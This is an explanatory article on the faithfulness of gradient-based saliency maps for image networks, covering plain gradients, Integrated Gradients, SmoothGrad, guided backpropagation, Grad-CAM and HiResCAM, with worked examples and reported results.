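# Faithfulness of gradient-based saliency maps for neural network representations

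## Networks, embeddings and the question a saliency map answers

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input, usually each pixel or region of an image, by how much it matters to a chosen output. People usually draw the map as a heatmap over the image. Gradient-based maps take their scores from derivatives, which training software already computes, so they take little computation to make. Researchers have argued for years about whether these maps are faithful, meaning that they agree with what the output depends on. The argument is partly about the methods and partly a result of people reading the same heatmap as an answer to different questions.

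### From pixels to logits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues write a neural network as a nested formula in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a large function from pixels to numbers.

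In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces one channel, whose grid of activations over image positions is called a feature map. The grids get coarser with depth; one common design ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. Pooling then averages each feature map to a single number, and the resulting 2,048 numbers form the embedding, the vector that represents the image in later steps. The layers up to and including pooling are the encoder. Averaging discards where on the grid each channel responded, which is the information a saliency map is meant to recover. Vision transformers, the other common architecture, hold one vector for each small square patch of the image. The values of one coordinate across the patches work much like a feature map.

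What follows the encoder is the head. For classification the head is often a single linear layer: for each class it takes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and adds a constant. That raw score is the class's logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …), and likewise for the other classes.

Explaining a class's logit can give a different saliency map from explaining its probability. With two classes, the probability p₁ depends only on the difference between the logits, z₁ − z₂, so a patch of the image can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the logit for "cat", without changing the logit for "dog". The slope of p₁ with respect to that difference is p₁(1 − p₁), which is about 0.01 at 99% confidence, so the probability can be nearly flat where the logits still respond strongly. In *Deep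 Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) synthesised images that a network would score highly for a class. They maximised the logit rather than the probability, because an optimiser can reach a high probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. They also used the logit for their saliency maps.

### The gradient, and the number it belongs to

In the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, raising x₁ by a small amount h changes the output by w₁h, so the rate of change along x₁ is w₁. The rate along x₂ is w₂, and the pair (w₁, w₂) is the gradient. It is the same everywhere because the function is linear. A network's logit is not linear in the pixels, so its gradient differs from image to image and describes how the logit changes only near the image where it is computed.

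Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that in a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their saliency map therefore scores each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative or, in a color image, by the largest of the absolute values for its red, green and blue components.

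A gradient has one entry per pixel only if the function returns a single number, called the target scalar. The network in Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 paper had 1,000 logits, so each photograph had 1,000 gradient maps, and they displayed the one for the highest-scoring class. Readers need to know which target scalar a heatmap belongs to in order to interpret it properly.

Choosing which output of a classifier to explain is fairly easy because the outputs have known meanings. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, give the example of a prostate cancer model with two outputs, the patient's probability of dying with treatment and without it. A doctor can request a map for either output, or for the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. An encoder without a head returns a vector whose coordinates have no names, and Crabbé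 and van der Schaar point out that the user has no obvious way to pick one to explain. Researchers have to construct a number from the embedding, such as its similarity to the embedding of another image, and the map depends on which number they construct.

Bare encoders are common because labels are expensive. Self-supervised training replaces human labels with a task built from the data. Contrastive training, used for the encoder SimCLR, makes two random crops of each image and adjusts the weights so that the two crops get similar embeddings and different images get dissimilar ones. Masked prediction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in; engineers then typically keep the encoder and discard the decoder, which did the filling in. Image-text matching, used for CLIP, trains an image encoder alongside a text encoder so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.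 None of these tasks needs a list of classes. Classes are introduced later, when someone trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the frozen encoder's embeddings or fine-tunes the encoder itself. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) reports that both practices are common in medical imaging, often with general-purpose encoders such as DINO and DINOv2.

### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Even with the target scalar fixed, a score on a region could be the answer to any of three questions.

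The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to show that sensitivity addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car in the first place. In the version they discuss, each score is a squared derivative, and the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. That total measures how steep the function is at the image, so it can be small even where the function's output is high.

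Contribution is how much of the output a part accounts for, and measuring it requires something to compare with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence. They model absence with a baseline, an input such as a black image for which the prediction is neutral. They also require completeness, which means that the contributions must add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Users have to choose the baseline, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise them to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they chose all zeros, the background of the image. DNA has no blank letter, so there they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged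 over shuffled copies of the sequence.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested which parts of an image mattered to a classifier by covering them and watching its output. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a teaching text, describes how they moved a small grey square over every location. In most places it made little difference, but the score for "Pomeranian" depended heavily on the dog's face. Such tests need a way to simulate a missing feature, and the 26 removal-based explanation methods identified in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) differ in how they do it. Some put in neutral values, others average over values drawn from a distribution, and a few train separate models without the feature. The size of the covered area also matters. When Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based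 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered an image with grey patches of several sizes, only the bigger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

For the linear function, an input's contribution equals the effect of removing it, and both equal the sensitivity times the input's difference from the baseline. With baseline (b₁, b₂), the sensitivity to x₁ is w₁ and the contribution of x₁ is w₁(x₁ − b₁). Removing x₁, by replacing it with b₁, lowers the output by the same amount. Removing both inputs lowers the output by the sum of their separate effects.

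Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. An investor deciding where to put new money needs the sensitivities, which favor the second investment because an extra dollar there adds 10 dollars to the final capital, compared with 1.05 in the first. Explaining the final 115,000 dollars requires the contributions, which are 105,000 from the first investment and 10,000 from the second.

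Ancona and colleagues also proved that contribution and removal agree only in the linear case. They studied five methods, four based on gradients and one that sets a single input to zero. They checked whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in the output when the whole group is removed. All five methods meet this condition for every group size if and only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they are equivalent. Otherwise, one score per input cannot fully describe how inputs interact.

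### Two inputs that can stand in for each other

The smallest example of such an interaction is f = max(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. The individual removal effects are therefore both 0, although the pair accounts for the entire output. A classifier may well behave this way on a photograph of two dogs, with the dog logit hardly changing when only one dog is covered.

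Measuring contribution gives a different result. By completeness, the two shares must add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues also ask for symmetry, which means that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal shares. Each input therefore gets ½.

Sensitivity to x₁ is not well defined at (1, 1). Raising x₁ slightly raises the output with it, but lowering x₁ slightly changes nothing. The slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the function has no gradient there. Software returns one anyway. *Autograd mechanics*, a guide to the widely used neural network library PyTorch, gives a general rule for convex functions such as this one, which is to take the shortest of the candidate gradients, here (½, ½). Not all of the library's functions handle ties this way. According to PyTorch's *torch.amax* page, amax splits the gradient evenly between tied values, while max, when it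 works along one specified axis, passes the gradient to a single element. A PyTorch forum thread, *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, includes this same example, where torch.max gives (0.5, 0.5) and Python's built-in max gives (1, 0). Two programs that compute the same function can therefore produce different saliency maps.

The difficulty remains after the tie is broken. At (1, 0.9) the gradient exists and is (1, 0). Removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.1, removing x₂ does nothing, and removing both lowers it by 1. The contribution of x₁ depends on how it is calculated. Sundararajan and colleagues propose Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and assigns the full 1 to x₁. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's effect on the output over the orders in which the inputs could be put back, and assigns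 0.55 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues note the same disagreement for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Their method assigns everything to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each input. They concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

Shrikumar and colleagues give an example, similar to the max example, in which sensitivity also fails. Their small network's output increases with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero for both inputs, and setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. Anyone who treats those zeros as contributions will conclude that neither input matters.

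The literature often conflates these questions. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) observes that many attribution methods, despite their apparent differences, equate a feature's contribution with the effect of removing it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) as measures of sensitivity that are unsuitable for stating a feature's effect on a particular prediction. Some of the disagreement between maps therefore does not mean that either map is wrong.

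### What people want to find out

Most people who draw saliency maps want to know whether the network uses the object, its surroundings, or some artefact of how the images were collected. Wang and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Accuracy on held-out photographs will not reveal this reliance on snow if the snow follows the same pattern in those photographs.

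The worry is greater with a shared encoder, because many later classifiers can inherit the same flaw. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, merged 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a public COVID-19 collection, and trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all the older X-rays correctly, but labelled 40% of the negative scans in the COVID-19 collection as positive. To explain these errors, Kauffmann and colleagues split the similarity between two embeddings into contributions from pairs of image regions. They found that the similarity between COVID-positive scans came from text-like annotations that appeared on both.

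Kauffmann and colleagues found related patterns in encoders for everyday photographs. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and a similar encoder, Barlow Twins, relied on the truck. On pictures of fish, all three responded to the people and ignored the fish. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the researchers attribute this to the cropping task, which a network can solve by recognising the person in the middle. They then checked the maps by changing the data. Pasting the logo onto every truck image lowered the accuracy of a classifier on CLIP's embeddings from 85.0% to 80.5%. On fish images that all contained people and were rebalanced across classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

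That check matters because an artefact can be present in the data, and even in the embedding, without affecting the prediction. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, stresses that even if a probe can read the hospital or scanner off an embedding, this does not show that a diagnosis made from the embedding relies on that information. In a benchmark of 20 pathology encoders that the review describes, several grouped tissue samples more by medical centre than by biology, so such artefacts do occur in embeddings. A saliency map is attractive here because it concerns how the output depends on the image, which is closer to use than to presence. However, *DDxBasis* (2026) notes that for medical classifiers, such maps show only where the evidence lies, not what it is. A bright spot over a skin lesion could mean that the network responds to the lesion's colour,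 border or texture.

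## Gradients taken at the input: sensitivity and contribution

The simplest saliency maps come from differentiating the target scalar with respect to the pixels. Five such methods recur in the literature, and they do not all measure the same thing. In the table, f is the target scalar, xᵢ is one input value (one colour component of one pixel) and bᵢ is the corresponding baseline value.

| Method | Score for input i | What it measures | What the user chooses |
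|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at the image | Sensitivity | Only f |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ | Contribution, roughly | Only f; the baseline is silently zero |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from b to x | Contribution | The baseline |
| SmoothGrad | The average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of the image | Sensitivity of a smoothed f | The amount of noise, the number of copies |
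| Guided backpropagation | ∂f/∂xᵢ, but with negative signals dropped at each ReLU | Neither | Only f |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify such methods by five choices: how to represent an absent feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, how to perturb the input, and which rule to use to pass a quantity back through the layers. Integrated Gradients belongs to their path-based family and the other four to their gradient and backpropagation family. Because these families group methods by how they compute scores, gradient times input is in the same family as the plain gradient, even though people read its scores as contributions. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods about a prediction is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

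### The plain gradient and gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues treated the plain gradient as a local linear approximation, and also read their map as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, but that is a guess about networks that does not follow from the definition of the gradient.

Their map drops the signs of the derivatives. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, explain why this can help with the example of a ball classifier, where a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background would have a positive one. They got clearer pictures by taking absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive sign indicates evidence for the class.

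Gradient times input extends the linear case, where wᵢxᵢ is the amount input i adds to the output. Its maps look sharper than those of the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the input image. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

These products can satisfy completeness even when f is not linear, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that they do so only for linear f is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network whose layers add no constants, doubling the image doubles the output, and the gradient stays the same all along the line from the all-zero image to x, so the products add up exactly to the output. Most real networks do add constants, and their output can level off.

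### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. As in the earlier two-input example from Shrikumar and colleagues, zero is the correct sensitivity but not the correct contribution.

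Sundararajan and colleagues turn this into a requirement: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Confusingly, they call the requirement "sensitivity", and the gradient, which measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, violates it. Integrated Gradients, which they designed to satisfy it, has the formula:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

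In the example, with b = 0 and x = 2, the point a fraction α of the way from b to x is 2α. The slope is 1 when α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output.

Completeness holds in general for the same reason that a car's speed, added up over a trip, gives the distance. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of every input's slope times its movement, and the method merely keeps a separate account for each input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that completeness is what allows people to read a score as a portion of the change in output. (It also brings limits of its own, which later theorems spell out.)

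Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is not close enough. In the toy example, if the slope at the kink is taken as 0, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993.

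Any smooth path from the baseline to the input would also give a complete set of scores, but would divide the total differently among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always meets the symmetry requirement described earlier. Their other main requirement is implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines as dependence only on the function, regardless of which network computes it. Gradients have this property, so averages of gradients do too.

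### What the baseline decides

Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for different baselines, each correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the method assigns ½ to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second input changes between the baseline and (1, 1).

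For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. A black image shows no objects, and its class score is usually near zero, so the contributions add up to roughly the photograph's score. The researchers concede that random noise would also qualify and that black may simply produce cleaner pictures of edges.

With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero at every black pixel, so the pixel's score is zero however strongly the network depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for gradient times input, where the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even if the network correctly recognises the ball. Checking whether the network used the ball requires a baseline that differs from the image at the ball's pixels, such as a plain white background.

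Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each image before training their network, so an all-zero input to that network represents the average image, not a black one. With a zero baseline, pixels that match the average therefore get no credit in this network.

Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that, for the same model and input, switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline can reverse the signs of most features' scores. Expected Gradients instead averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. No single colour then automatically scores zero, but the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for those baselines, which is harder to picture than the difference from its output for a black image.

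Sarpong and Commey say that baseline dependence counts as a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the resulting map as canonical. This is a fair rule for reporting, but it doesn't help a reader whose well-labelled map shows a comparison that nobody wanted to make.

### Guided backpropagation

Ordinary backpropagation computes a gradient by sending a signal backwards from the output, layer by layer. At each ReLU, it lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Wang and colleagues explain that guided backpropagation also blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. This was meant to show only the features that activate a unit, not those that suppress it. They point out that the method therefore cannot identify negative influences on the output.

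Guided backpropagation can also lose positive influences. The output of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) falls as the ReLU's value rises, so the backward signal reaching the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks this negative signal and gives 0 for every x, even at x = 0.5, where the true slope is 1. For x ≥ 0, the same function can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Guided backpropagation then gives the correct value of 1 at x = 0.5, but also gives 1 at x = 2, where the true slope is 0. The score therefore depends on how the function is written, and it measures neither sensitivity nor contribution.

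Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, though it was prone to fail on images with uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the weakest at separating the evidence for one class from the evidence for the other in pictures with two recognisable objects. Its maps change little even when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, so their sharpness is poor evidence of faithfulness.

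### Why plain gradients look like noise

A plain gradient map of a photograph usually shows scattered bright pixels, loosely concentrated around the object. To look for the cause, Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a random perturbation to an image, one so small that a person could not tell the first image from the last. The network classified every image in the sequence correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

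A ReLU network behaves this way because it is piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps when the image crosses into another piece, where a different set of ReLUs is active. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied these jumps in small networks with one input, one output and 200 units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

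They also derived how fast this happens. A gradient is a sum over the routes through the network on which every ReLU is active. In their model, half of the units in a layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, so the share of one input's active routes that are also active for the other halves with each layer. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, which is below 0.001 after ten layers. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, preserve much more of the correlation. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations), the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales down what each block adds.

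This analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. It also concerns gradients at different inputs, whereas the grain in a saliency map is variation between neighbouring pixels of one image. Shattering therefore explains the grain less directly than it explains why small changes to the image change the map so much.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) found in *Saliency Strikes Back* that one source of the grain is how convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole signal to that one position. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which gets stronger with each such layer on the way back to the pixels. The same pattern appeared in an untrained ResNet50, a common residual network, and mostly disappeared when the researchers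 replaced max-pooling with averaging. At least some of the grain therefore comes from the architecture, not from what the network learned.

### Smoothing and filtering

With n noisy copies and Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ, the SmoothGrad score is:

SGᵢ = (1/n) × the sum over the n copies of ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε)

Smilkov and colleagues settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. As they acknowledge, there was no ground truth to compare with, so they inspected 200 random images by eye and judged the maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

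SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, so it corrects for saturation only when the noise happens to move the input out of the saturated region. In the example above, at x = 2, the smoothed slope equals the probability that the noise moves x below 1, which is about 0.02 with σ = 0.5. The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, where the network was not trained. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these samples as a second source of noise, which SmoothGrad itself introduces, and puts their share at up to 12.6%.

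FORGrad, the method of Muzellec and colleagues, filters the gradient and leaves the image unchanged. It splits the gradient into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to pixel-by-pixel alternation, discards those above a cut-off and reassembles the rest. The researchers chose the cut-off for each network and saliency method by maximising a faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then measured the same score on 1,280 others. The score is high if inserting a map's highest-ranked pixels first quickly raises the predicted probability and deleting them first quickly lowers it. The table gives the score before and after filtering for ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). In the middle column, the researchers filled the missing pixels with random noise instead of a constant.

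| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet50, noise fill | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.17 → 0.28 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

Filtering raised the plain gradient's score on ResNet50 by a large amount, and the gain remained when the fill was changed. The gains for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients mostly disappeared with the new fill. On a third network, ConvNeXt, filtering lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. The plain gradient gained very little on the transformer, which fits the explanation for the grain because the transformer has no max-pooling.

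Tuning FORGrad's cut-off on the same score used to evaluate it favours the method, even when the tuning and evaluation images are separate. On a second score, which checks whether the pixel scores predict the effect of removing random sets of pixels, filtering made almost no difference (0.40 before and 0.39 after for the plain gradient on ResNet50). Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the second score, which gave 0.31 to maps of randomly scattered pixels but only 0.14 to random smooth blobs. The main score did not favour smooth blobs, so smoothness alone does not explain FORGrad's gains on it.

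### Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

Smilkov and colleagues leave open the possibility that the noisy map is faithful, and that the seemingly random pixels it highlights really are central to the decision. The plain gradient is always correct in one sense, since it describes exactly how f responds to an infinitesimal change. Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad, if it keeps the signs of the derivatives when averaging, is also an exact gradient, but of a smoothed function whose value at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. Taking absolute values before averaging, as is common, produces a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed version of f.

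Describing the averaged function can still be the better choice. Suppose f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a straight line with tiny ripples. Its slope swings between −9 and 11, but moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 1.01. The plain gradient is correct, but it is nearly useless for predicting the effect of any change big enough to see. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 gives a slope of almost exactly 1. Someone studying adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that alter a network's answer, would want the plain gradient because it includes the ripples.

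Muzellec and colleagues found evidence that the high frequencies in the gradient are mostly noise. With the high frequencies removed, gradients predicted how the output changes with the image about as accurately as the full gradient did. Shuffled gradients and gradients set to zero were much less accurate.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, are more suspicious of smoothing. They treat a smoothed map as the gradient of a stand-in for the network, and define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between that gradient and the network's own, accumulated over the data. The plain gradient therefore has a gap of zero. Since the stand-in is usually implicit, they estimate the gap by comparing the average frequency of the two maps, a measure of how fine-grained they are. For a small ReLU network trained on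 Imagenette, a reduced version of ImageNet, the average frequency was 0.390 in their units for the plain gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, an estimated gap of 0.104.

This measures faithfulness only for people who want local sensitivity, because it treats the gradient as the truth. The estimate is also weak, because it compares only how grainy the maps are. Integrated Gradients measures contribution and can differ completely from the gradient, as it does under saturation, yet its gap on the same network was just 0.007 because its maps are about as grainy as the gradient's.

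Mehrpanah and colleagues got a more useful result by training the same architecture with a ReLU whose kink is rounded off, which lowered the average frequency of the plain gradient to 0.202. This gradient is cleaner than SmoothGrad's map of the original network, and it is the true gradient of the network people would use. The method doesn't help explain an already trained network, because the rounded network is a different function and may rely on different parts of the image.

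## Gradient-weighted activation maps: CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Pixel gradients pass back through every layer, and some of those layers make them grainy. Gradient-weighted activation methods stop at the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The best-known method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The paper argues that the last convolutional layers are the best compromise because their channels respond to features such as object parts and still record positions, which fully connected layers lose. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted a different animal for each.

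### From feature maps to a heatmap

Take the encoder from the first section, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. Write Aₖ(p) for the activation of channel k at position p, Z for the number of positions (here 49) and y for the target scalar. Grad-CAM then has seven steps:

1. Choose a layer and a target. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer and a class's logit, but any differentiable number will do, such as the log probability of a caption.
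2. Compute ∂y/∂Aₖ(p) for every channel and position, which gives 100,352 numbers.
3. Average them over positions to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum over p of ∂y/∂Aₖ(p).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps into a single 7 by 7 map: L(p) = the sum over k of αₖAₖ(p).
5. Apply a ReLU.
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells.
7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

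Step 4 multiplies a gradient by an activation, so people read the map as showing contributions, as they do with gradient times input. The implicit baseline is again zero, here a set of all-zero feature maps.

Grad-CAM first differentiates the class score before the softmax, but *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) found that some implementations differentiate the probability after the softmax instead. With two classes, the final rescaling turns the result into a map of the difference between the logits, so a "dog" map can highlight regions that only count against "cat".

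The ReLU discards negative evidence. If three cells score 5, 1 and −4, they add 2 to the logit, but the map shows only the 6 units of positive evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by its effect on localisation. They drew a box around the brightest region of each map and counted an error if the box or the predicted class was wrong. On ImageNet the error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. They attribute the negative values to other classes in the image, which is a good reason to drop them when the aim is to find the object. Someone who wants to know why the score is not higher needs the negative values, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest showing them in a second map made with the sign of the gradient reversed.

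Rescaling a heatmap discards its absolute scale. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM still located both animals, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness to such attacks. However, a reader couldn't tell from the cat heatmap that the network had given "tiger cat" almost no probability.

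Enlarging the map cannot restore detail finer than its grid. On an image 224 pixels wide, each of the 49 cells covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth outline of the highlighted region comes from interpolation. Selvaraju and colleagues add finer detail in Guided Grad-CAM by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. Details such as stripes and whiskers then look convincing, but they come from guided backpropagation, which measures neither sensitivity nor contribution.

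### The case where Grad-CAM is exact

The averaging in step 3 makes sense in light of an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only for networks in which global average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. For a class with weights wₖ and bias b, the logit of such a network is

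y = b + the sum over k of wₖ × (1/Z) × the sum over p of Aₖ(p).

Swapping the two sums gives

y − b = (1/Z) × the sum over p of M(p), where M(p) = the sum over k of wₖAₖ(p).

M is the CAM map. Each cell holds what that position adds to the logit, apart from the factor 1/Z.

Grad-CAM gives the same map here. The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(p) is wₖ/Z at every position, so its average over positions is also wₖ/Z, and the unrectified Grad-CAM map is M(p)/Z. The constant disappears in the rescaling. Before the ReLU, the 49 values add up exactly to the logit minus its bias, which is completeness at the level of the feature maps. (Zhou and colleagues pool by summing and set the bias to zero, so in their version M itself adds up to the logit.)

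Averaging the gradients loses no information in this case because each channel's gradient is the same at every position. Draelos and Carin note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have this design. The objections to averaging therefore don't apply to these networks as long as the user explains the layer that feeds the pooling.

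VGG and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, instead end in several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with pooling and retrain, which raised the classification error from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Grad-CAM became popular partly because it doesn't require changing or retraining the network. It can be computed for almost any convolutional network, but the average is only an approximation in networks without the CAM design.

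### Averaging over positions that count differently

If one channel has two positions with activations (3, 3), and a linear head gives them weights (2, 0), the score is 6 and comes entirely from the first position. The gradient is (2, 0). Grad-CAM averages this to 1 and multiplies the activations by it, which gives (3, 3) and credits both positions equally. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a remedy, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives (6, 0). The table adds two less favourable cases and shows all values before the ReLU.

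| Activations | Head weights | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (2, 0) | 6 | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (2, −2) | 4 | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |

In the second row, Grad-CAM is brightest at the position that has no effect. In the third row, the weights cancel and the map is blank even though the score is 4.

For many channels, the HiResCAM map is

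H(p) = the sum over k of ∂y/∂Aₖ(p) × Aₖ(p).

If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one linear layer, the gradient at each position is the linear layer's weight there. Each cell of H is therefore that position's contribution to the logit, and the cells sum to the logit minus its bias. This gives Draelos and Carin's guarantee that the positive cells are exactly the grid positions that raise the logit.

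Draelos and Carin's guarantee applies only when the feature maps come from the last convolutional layer and a single linear layer follows. The levelling-off example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows why it does not extend to other networks. If the head behaves like their small network, HiResCAM gives a blank map at (1, 1) even though the output is 1.

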